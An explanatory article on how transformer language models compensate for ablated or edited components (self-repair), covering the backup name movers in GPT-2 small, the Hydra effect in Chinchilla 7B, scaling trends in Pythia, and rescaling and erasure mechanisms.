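# How neural networks compensate for ablated or edited parts

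## What compensation after an intervention is

Compensation after an intervention is a change in the later parts of a neural network that makes up for the removal or alteration of an earlier part. A researcher switches off one piece of a trained network during a run and expects the output to drop by the amount that piece supplied. It often drops by much less, because other pieces now supply some of what is missing. This is usually called self-repair, and it happens within a single run, without changing the network's weights (the numbers set by training). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the first account of it in a language model.

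This subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. Switching parts off is one of their main methods, and self-repair makes the results harder to interpret.

### How a transformer arrives at its output

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each component in these layers takes its input from the vector and adds its output back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its final value is the starting vector plus everything the components added.

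The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head working at the last word assigns weights, called its attention, to the words before it and brings information from the heavily weighted words into the residual stream at the last word. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing that position's vector through many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers number heads by layer and then by order within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

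After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and a final matrix turns it into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *d*, its probability is e^*d* times as high. A difference of 1 makes a token 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable.

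Because the stream is a sum, a logit is very nearly a sum as well. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, express the logit of a given token as

logit = w · C₁ + w · C₂ + … + w · Cₙ + b

where Cᵢ is the output of component *i*, w is the direction in the stream that raises that token's logit, and b is a constant. The equation holds only with the normalisation scale fixed at its value in that run. With that proviso, each term is one component's share of the logit, and a researcher can work out how much of a lost output came back and which components supplied it.

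### Kinds of ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output before later layers receive it, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different text.

The choice of ablation method affects the result. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a sort of constant. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies from text to text. Resample ablation has the advantage of using a value the component really produces, but any single replacement also brings in unrelated information from its own prompt. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023),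 in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts.

All of these methods can put a network into an internal state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that a model may behave erratically in such a state, and that some of what looks like self-repair may be a by-product of the disturbance. They advise against zero ablation in particular, since it changes the length of the residual stream vector the most.

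### Direct and total effect

Two quantities measure how much a component matters to a logit. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit, with all other components held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it respond.

Suppose that in the intact network the logit for "Mary" is 3.5. Head A supplies 2.0 of this, head B in a later layer supplies 0.5, and everything else supplies 1.0. If we set A's output to zero and hold the rest at their old values, the logit falls to 1.5, so A's direct effect is 2.0. If we instead let the later layers recompute with A at zero, B supplies 1.6 and the rest still supplies 1.0. The logit is then 2.6, so A's total effect is only 0.9. The difference of 1.1 between the two effects is the extra amount B supplied in response to the ablation.

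Without self-repair, the total effect of a helpful component should be at least as large as its direct effect. Ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that use its output, which is why an early component can have a large total effect but almost no direct effect. A total effect well below the direct effect therefore suggests that something downstream compensated. Equal total and direct effects do not rule out compensation, because an equal amount of downstream damage may have offset it.

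### The discovery in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the average margin was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

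Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" has occurred before. Another group uses that signal to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". In the last step, three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it into the output. They call these heads name movers. To check that the heads copy names in general, they passed the vectors of various names through each head's output matrices alone. The original name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

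Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, also attend to the right name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging protects the model against large losses when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more general account of 10.7, in which the head lowers a token's logit when earlier components predict that token and it has already appeared in the text, making the model less overconfident.

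Wang and colleagues came across compensation during a routine check. They had found several heads of every type, so they ablated all three known name movers together to see whether they had missed any others. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again in the ablated network, heads that had contributed little before were now supplying the name. They selected the eight strongest heads that did not already belong to another group and named them backup name movers.

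In the intact network, four of the eight backup heads behave much like weak name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two follow the repeated name. Wang and colleagues say that their cut-off for counting a head as a backup was arbitrary. The negative name movers also compensated, by subtracting less from the correct name's score than before, and one of them, head 10.7, even began to add to it. That fits the later account of this head, since it has much less to suppress once the copying heads are gone.

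Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to do without them. But dropout cannot be necessary, because McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect again in the same model and recorded where the margin came from before and after the ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, so the right name went from about 13 times as likely as the wrong one to about 10 times. This 11% loss can't be compared directly with the 5% loss in 2022 to conclude that the effect shrank, because Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and one main sentence template, while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and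 15 templates.

| Source of the margin | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct effect was almost as large as the entire margin. If nothing else in the network had responded, the margin would have dropped to about 0.05, leaving the two names almost equally likely. Instead, the network recovered about nine tenths of the loss. The documented backups account for roughly half of the recovery. The other half came from the remaining heads, including the two negative name movers, whose combined contribution to the margin changed from negative to positive. These shares are approximate because most of the entries for the heads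 vary by around 0.15 between samples of prompts. Gong and colleagues also computed each column with the normalisation scale of its own run, so part of the growth may be due to rescaling.

Each backup head changes only a little. Head 10.6 attends strongly to the right name even in the intact network, but it adds only 0.07 to the margin there, compared with 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Replacing three strong heads takes many such small increases, and an experimenter who ablates one group at a time will underestimate the importance of both groups. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

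### Redundancy, self-repair and recovery through retraining

After losing a part, a network can keep or regain a function in different ways, and people sometimes use "compensation" loosely for all of them.

Redundancy means that several parts already do the same work in the intact network. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. Removing one leaves the answer unchanged, even though the other does nothing new. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfect duplicates. Overlap is more likely within a narrow task, where parts that behave differently across the full range of text may happen to do the same thing.

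In self-repair, the surviving parts change what they contribute when another part is ablated. The change happens during the forward pass, while the weights stay fixed, and disappears as soon as the ablation is removed. Distinguishing self-repair from redundancy requires measuring contributions, not just accuracy. Suppose heads A and B each add 2.0 to the logit for "Mary". If B still adds 2.0 after A is ablated, the logit falls by the full 2.0 and there has been no self-repair, even though the model may well still answer "Mary".

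In practice the two are less clearly separate. Rushing and Nanda report that some of the backup name movers move names on general text without any ablation. These heads therefore already have the ability, and ablation changes whether they use it on IOI sentences. A head that is a backup on those sentences may be a regular working part elsewhere.

Recovery through retraining differs from self-repair, which happens within one pass through the network. In retraining, researchers remove a function and then train the network further, and repeated weight updates rebuild the function, possibly in other parts of the network. Whatever retraining restores remains in the weights. The IOI experiments provide no evidence about this process, because Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues kept the weights of GPT-2 small fixed.

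### Why this matters for changing a goal

Someone who wants to change what a network pursues has to find the parts responsible and then check that the change worked, and self-repair can mislead them at both steps. Judged by ablation alone, the three name movers seem to be worth 0.28 of the margin, about a ninth of what they supply, so a searcher might dismiss them as unimportant. McGrath and colleagues caution against reading a weak ablation result that way. After the ablation, an engineer who inspects the three heads will find that they contribute exactly zero and may think the job is done, while the model still favors the right name by about ten to one. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search than about exact measurement. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they tend to stand out even when later parts hide a good share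 of their effect. This helps with finding parts, but much less with confirming a removal, because the function that survives is what the engineer wanted to remove. Copying a name is also far simpler than pursuing a goal, and the IOI results do not settle whether a network would restore a goal in the same way.

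## Measuring how much of an ablation is compensated

To measure compensation, researchers run a network twice on the same text, once intact and once with a part ablated, and compare what each component adds to the output. Wang and colleagues did this for three known heads and one type of sentence. McGrath and colleagues extended the comparison to every layer of a larger model, and Rushing and Nanda extended it to single heads on ordinary text. Both teams found that later components often restore some of what an ablation removes. The amount restored depends on the model, the component and the token, and some ways of calculating it give misleading figures.

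### The clean run and the ablated run

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a token, run the intact network on a text, and record each component's direct effect on that token's logit. This is the clean run.
2. Run the network on the same text again, ablate one component, and let everything after it recompute.
3. Record every component's direct effect in this ablated run.
4. Subtract the clean values from the ablated ones, component by component.

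Components before the ablated one show no change, because a transformer computes its layers in order. The ablated component's own direct effect drops to about zero. Any change after that component is the network's response to the ablation.

Both sets of direct effects should use the normalisation scale of the clean run. Otherwise every direct effect would shift a little, even for components whose output stayed the same. Subtracting the average of all the logits from each one also helps, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and should not count as damage or repair.

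Measured compensation also depends on the choice of token. McGrath and colleagues track the token that the intact model considers most likely, while Rushing and Nanda track the token that comes next in the text. When the intact model's top guess is wrong, compensation on the first measure means recovering that wrong guess.

Rushing and Nanda summarise the response to an ablation in one number:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

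Here Δlogit is the logit in the ablated run minus the logit in the clean run, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Ablation reduces this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up three fifths of the loss.

The same arithmetic covers the other possible outcomes:

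| Head's direct effect | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: more came back than was lost |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components did worse as well |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a head that lowered the logit |

The meaning of a negative value therefore depends on the sign of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call negative self-repair of a helpful head "downstream breakage". It happens when later components that relied on the head's output work less well without it.

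The formula uses only the final logit and one head's direct effect, so it measures how much compensation occurs but not where it comes from. To find the source, Rushing and Nanda add up the changes in direct effect over all later heads and all later MLP layers, and attribute the rest to the final normalisation.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, each cut off just before the answer. For example, one prompt is about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and the model should continue with "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time.

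Resample ablation reduced a layer's direct effect to about zero on average over 15 replacement outputs, though the results varied a good deal between individual replacements.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which suggests compensation. The two measures of importance were also only weakly correlated outside the late layers, so ranking layers by ablation would give quite a different order from ranking them by direct effect.

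Comparing direct effects showed which layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the clean run. The other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the compensation is usually incomplete. Many MLP layers, which lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, also compensated by lowering it less after the ablation.

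To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in all the later layers. For an ablated attention layer *m*, the compensatory effect is

CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer *l*), for *l* > *m*, + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer *l*), for *l* ≥ *m*

where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the clean run. The MLP sum starts at *m* itself because, in this model, each layer's MLP comes after its attention. For an ablated MLP layer, both sums start at *m* + 1. The sum has no separate term for the final normalisation, which Rushing and Nanda's formula includes.

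McGrath and colleagues then fitted a straight line for each attention layer, relating the compensatory effect on each prompt to the layer's direct effect on that prompt. The slope gives the typical share of the loss that later layers restore. The variance explained measures how consistent the relation is across prompts. It peaked at 92% at layer 23, which means that the size of the loss on a prompt was a very good guide to the size of the response, not that later layers restored 92% of the logit.

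The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete on average. McGrath and colleagues estimate that compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. At that rate, an ablation that directly removed 1.0 from the logit would lower it by a net 0.3 or so.

The source of the compensation changed with depth. Attention accounted for much more of the response after ablations in early layers than in later ones. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less than they had before the ablation. The most regular compensation in the model was therefore mostly not a Hydra effect in the narrow sense, in which one attention layer compensates for another.

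### Single heads on ordinary text

These experiments did not show whether compensation depended on factual prompts or on removing a whole layer of heads at once. Rushing and Nanda tested both possibilities by ablating one head at a time on the Pile, a large mixed text collection used to train the Pythia models. Their models ranged from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They generally used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others.

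Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly cover tokens where the head has almost no direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested. The repair was generally partial, leaving a small but noticeable drop in the logit, and its extent varied widely between heads in the same layer. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads.

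The variation between tokens was larger still. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 showed clear compensation on average, but individual tokens were scattered far from that average. Heads 20.14 and 23.1 showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Head 20.14 is more surprising, because its direct effects were often substantial. Rushing and Nanda take this as a sign that compensation may be nearly complete for some heads. They picked the four heads by hand, so the plots show the range of behaviour but not how common each pattern is.

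On some tokens the model compensated so much that the correct token's logit rose after the ablation, and the model predicted the text better even though the ablated head had been helping it do so. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data.

This is much less orderly than the 92% at layer 23 in Chinchilla. Ablating single heads also gave noisy results, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing entire layers was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. The difference may be partly due to the text. The Counterfact prompts all ask for the same kind of completion, whereas the Pile includes code, dialogue and encyclopedia articles, and different later components may respond to the ablation in each case.

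### Choosing what to ablate

Ablating a whole layer has a large, easily measured effect, but it removes everything the layer does. Some later components will compensate for the lost output, while others will fail because they lack information the layer supplied. The measurement gives only the net effect of both.

Whole layers in newer models pose a further difficulty, because they can correct each other even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where −1 is an exact reversal and 0 means that the outputs are unrelated. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed the correction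 in the next layer.

If a researcher ablates a layer in such a model, the correction that would have followed it should shrink too. Any effect of this shrinkage on the chosen logit will count as self-repair. The layer's direct effect then overstates its final contribution, and some of the measured "repair" only removes this overstatement. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, so percentages for whole layers may not be comparable across model families.

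Ablating a single head disturbs the network less. However, several heads may do the same job, and each then looks dispensable when ablated alone, as happened with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues therefore remeasure other heads after removing a whole set, but this requires knowing which heads belong in the set.

### Averages and fractions

Many summaries go wrong when they report compensation as a percentage, because the percentage can be misleading when the ablated head's direct effect is small. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 1.00 on one token, of which the network restores 0.40, or 40%. On another token, the same head might have a direct effect of only 0.02, and the logit might happen to rise by 0.08 after the ablation. The self-repair is then 0.10, or 500% of the direct effect.

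| Way of summarising the two tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the two percentages (40% and 500%) | 270% |
| The same average, with values capped at 100% | 70% |
| Total restored divided by total lost (0.50 / 1.02) | 49% |

Almost all of the damage occurred on a token where 40% was compensated, yet the simplest average suggests massive overcompensation. Rushing and Nanda dealt with this problem by keeping only the top 2% of tokens and limiting each percentage to between 0 and 100.

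Both remedies have drawbacks. A capped average of 30% could mean that the network restored 30% on every token, or that it restored everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda warn of a similar ambiguity in one of their own figures, for the share due to normalisation. The filter also selects unusual tokens. When one head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably do too, and Rushing and Nanda expect this to increase the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling. Their averages therefore describe a head at its most active rather than its typical behaviour.

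Dividing the total restored by the total lost avoids extreme values, because tokens with tiny direct effects carry little weight. But this ratio can hide large differences between tokens. If two tokens each lose 1.0, and the network restores nothing on one and 2.0 on the other, the ratio is 1, the same as if both had been perfectly repaired. No repair and too much repair are different problems for anyone checking an intervention. Plotting each token's direct effect against the change in the logit makes both visible.

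### Damage that the direct effect does not capture

Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair uses a component's direct effect as the damage expected from ablating it if no other component responds. This works for components that write straight to the output, but it works badly for early layers, which in Chinchilla had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

Suppose an early head has a direct effect of 0.1, and ablating it lowers the logit by 1.5. The formula gives −1.5 − (−0.1) = −1.4, which looks like damage with no compensation. But the logit might have fallen by 3.0 if no later component had adapted. The network would then have compensated for half of the damage, which the formula doesn't show.

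Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that direct effects become a less reliable guide to which components compensate the further a component is from the output. They argue that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. In four instruction-tuned models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, they instead intervene on a candidate component in the altered network and measure how much the final answer changes, which includes the component's effects through other components.

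It is therefore unclear how much of the apparent lack of compensation for early layers is real and how much is compensation that the usual measure misses. The same pattern appears in networks that make predictions from tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that when an early layer was skipped, the layers after it did not make up for the loss, but they clearly did when a middle or later layer was skipped.

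Some functions hardly appear in the next-token logit. A previous-token head, for instance, only passes along which token came before, for other heads to use. Induction heads use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that later components do not compensate for either type of head, but they describe this as anecdotal and call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

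The alternative is to score the behaviour itself. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for induction, using blocks of random tokens that occur twice. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed up to 63.7% of the gain from the repetition. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 large, at 3.6%, and GPT-2 medium, at 4.7%.

So the behaviour can survive the loss of the heads that seem most responsible for it, but we cannot tell self-repair from redundancy using a behavioural score alone. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while removing the same number of heads from outside the group destroyed 2.9%. Induction in that model seems to involve a large part of the network, so there could be a lot of redundancy. Anyone who edits a disposition that shapes whole answers faces the same trade-off, because there is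 no single token to follow and a score for the behaviour does not break down neatly into contributions from components.

### Compensation and model size

The most detailed comparison across model sizes comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They returned to the IOI task and to six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the correct name to zero, and accounted for the result with the equation

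H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct effect that the ablated heads lost, and H is the fall in the margin between the two names. The other three terms make up the compensation. R is how much less the heads that suppress the correct name subtract after the ablation, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, for example, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of compensation. B supplied 0.51 of this and R 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for N.

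To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues adjusted each ablation to remove roughly the same amount, about 0.8 logits. Ablating the same number of heads in every model would remove different amounts, since the top ten heads supply 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. They made the adjustments on one set of prompts and took the measurements on 2,000 new ones. The last two columns below follow from their figures for D and H.

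| Pythia model | Direct effect removed (D) | Fall in the margin (H) | Restored (D − H) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.86 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 1.02 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.78 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcompensated slightly, ending with a larger margin than before the ablation. The three larger ones restored less than half of the margin they had lost. Compensation looks more like it drops in a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than like it declines steadily with size, and the two largest models compensated about equally.

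The share also depends on how much the experimenter removes, so a percentage means little without that amount. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the top ten heads regardless of their size, the 410M model restored about 80% and the 12B model about 29%.

A large model can have backups even when its net compensation is low. At 12B, the remaining attention heads, excluding the suppressing ones, together added only 0.07 logits after the ablation. But when Gupta and colleagues held the heads that had responded most helpfully at their clean output, so that they could not adjust, the margin fell by a further 0.30. The small total may be because helpful and harmful changes largely cancel, though Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. The helpful attention response was also more spread out at 12B, where it took 34 heads to account for at least 90% of it, compared with one head in the 1B model.

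Models also compensate for damage milder than ablation. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, which weakens the heads without disabling them. The 410M model restored about 45% of the lost direct effect and the 12B model about 9%, with some variation among the sizes in between. In OPT, an older family of models from Meta, the restored share fell from 59% at 125 million parameters to 2% at 6.7 billion.

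The evidence for this trend is limited to one trained model of each size and one task, IOI, and the error estimates cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. When Gupta and colleagues ablated heads in OPT instead of rounding their weights, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model compensated substantially, although those tests did not match the amount of damage across sizes. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% in its middle layers, more than twice the share in Pythia-6.9B, but the two figures can't be compared directly because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, used factual prompts and chose a different kind of ablation. None of these experiments included a model above 12 billion parameters, so extending the decline to the much larger models now in use would be a guess.

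## The mechanisms that restore the output

When an ablation lowers a logit by less than the removed component's direct effect, something between that component and the output has compensated for the rest. Researchers have found several ways this happens, and more than one often occurs in the same run. The final normalisation can enlarge the remaining signal, later neurons and heads that had been lowering the same logit can lower it less, and other heads can take over the removed head's function. The difference matters when checking an edit, because enlarging the remaining signal restores part of the logit's value, whereas a later head that copies the right name restores the function itself.

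### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the stream vector. Calculations of direct effects use the value of S from the clean run, but in an ablated run the network computes a new value, S′, which changes every logit.

Rushing and Nanda work out the consequence for the simplest case, a last-layer head in a parallel model such as Pythia-160M, which has only the normalisation after it. If the ablation changes the head's direct effect by ΔDE, the logit at the old scale would be logit + ΔDE. Dividing the stream by S′ instead of S multiplies this by S/S′:

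new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the contribution lost by ablating the head. If the ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term counteracts this loss.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.3, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.300 and the second is 1.02 × −0.3 = −0.306, so the logit falls by only 0.006. Almost the entire loss has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output. With the same ratio and the same loss, other starting logits give very different results:

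| Logit before the ablation | Change in the logit | Share of the 0.3 restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.306 | −2% |
| 5 | −0.206 | 31% |
| 15 | −0.006 | 98% |
| 25 | +0.194 | 165% |

The share of the lost output that is restored depends on how strongly the rest of the network favours the token. This may explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, including cases where the logit rose after the ablation.

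Rushing and Nanda centre the logits, so a logit of 0 is the average. Rescaling moves the logits away from that average and widens the gap between any two tokens by (S/S′ − 1) times its size. When S/S′ is 1.02, a gap of 10 logits grows by 0.2, which is noticeable because a head's direct effect counts as large when it exceeds 1.

Removing a helpful head's output shortens the stream because the output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. If the stream has length 100 and the output has length 5, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 between them, removing the output leaves a stream of length 98.1. The original stream is then about 1.02 times as long as the new one. Replacing the output with an unrelated vector of length 5 gives nearly the same ratio, because the new vector is unlikely to point along the stream.

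To see how often this happens, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on a million tokens and kept the 2% on which its direct effect was highest. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the model's last layer could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been helping, which only the normalisation could have caused. One last-layer head in GPT-2 small, however, gave similar ratios under all three methods.

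Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers of the models they tested. They treat this as a rough indication because they filtered the tokens and capped the percentages. They also sometimes describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a network restores 60% of a loss and rescaling restores 30% of the loss, rescaling accounts for half of the repair.

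Rescaling can be a side effect of ablation, but some networks also use it in normal operation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but write almost entirely into directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. When an entropy neuron becomes more active, it makes the stream longer without favouring any token, so all the logits shrink towards their average and the model becomes less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in several model families, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

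Each ablation was run twice, once with the network recomputing S and once with S held at its clean value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two versions changed the model's prediction loss by about the same amount. For six entropy neurons, holding S fixed made the effect much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it.

Entropy neurons also complicate the 30% estimate. Rushing and Nanda attribute to normalisation whatever the later heads and MLP layers do not account for. If an ablation made a later entropy neuron less active, the norm of the residual stream would fall and the logits would grow. Because the neuron has almost no direct effect on the logits, their method would attribute this growth to normalisation, even though the neuron had responded to the ablation.

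#### Checking with the scale held fixed

An experimenter can separate rescaling from other kinds of compensation by repeating the ablation with the normalisation frozen at its values from the unablated run. Any compensation that disappears depended on rescaling.

Gong and colleagues tested how freezing the normalisation affects the search for backups to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Their method, co-ablation, ranks heads by how much their importance grows when the name movers are removed. When the normalisation could change, the ranking placed a documented backup above another head with a probability of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Freezing the normalisation throughout the network raised this to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, because rescaling had been making many unrelated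 heads look more important.

Ahmad and colleagues used a different kind of intervention and found an even smaller role for rescaling. Their models judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and in stronger versions pushed them further in that direction. They then measured how later neurons' contributions to the correct verdict changed.

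If rescaling were the only cause, every contribution would be multiplied by S/S′. On true statements, one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −2.86 in the intact model and +4.08 after the strongest intervention, a change of 6.94. The ratio was 0.890, so rescaling alone would have moved the contribution to about −2.55, a change of 0.315, or 4.5% of the observed change. Ahmad and colleagues made twelve such comparisons, using one neuron in each of three models. In six, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. In the other six, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the observed change.

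This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because exchanging one signal for its opposite removes nothing from the stream, and in the Qwen example the stream vector became longer. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not apply to deletions, for which they still recommend freezing the scale. When Gupta and colleagues deleted heads in GPT-2 XL, the normalisation supplied roughly a seventh of the compensation. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on what the experimenter removes and what replaces it.

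Rescaling also multiplies the remaining margin between two tokens by a positive number, so it cannot restore the right name's lead once the wrong name is ahead. In GPT-2 small, the margin after the name movers were removed was about 45 times what would have remained without any compensation. Rescaling that increases the margin by only a few per cent cannot explain this, even allowing for sampling error in the small uncompensated margin.

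### Neurons that stop cancelling

Some later components lower a logit because an earlier component has raised it. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. Rushing and Nanda illustrate it with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x. The difference of 0.7x counts as self-repair, and this form of it is called anti-erasure.

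This only works if the later component depends on the earlier one. If a third component, before both of them, instead causes the +x and the −0.7x separately, ablating the component that adds x leaves the −0.7x in place, and the logit falls by the full x. To show erasure, the experimenter therefore has to ablate the first component and see whether the second one's contribution changes, because opposite contributions in a clean run can occur in either case.

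McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to distinguish erasure from replacement. In both, an early component outputs a value u, and the network adds its output to that of a later component to get the result. In the erasure network, the later component's output is always the negative of the early one's, so the result is always 0. In the replacement network, the later component outputs 0 while the early one works and u when it fails, so the result is always u. Ablating the early component therefore changes neither result, but in the erasure network that component never influenced the result, while in the replacement network the later component takes over producing u.

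The same distinction applies when the cancellation is partial. In the example with 0.7x, the early component's net effect on the final logit was only 0.3x, and the ablation removed all of it. A smaller drop than expected may therefore mean that the direct effect overestimated the component's contribution, rather than that its function moved to another part of the network.

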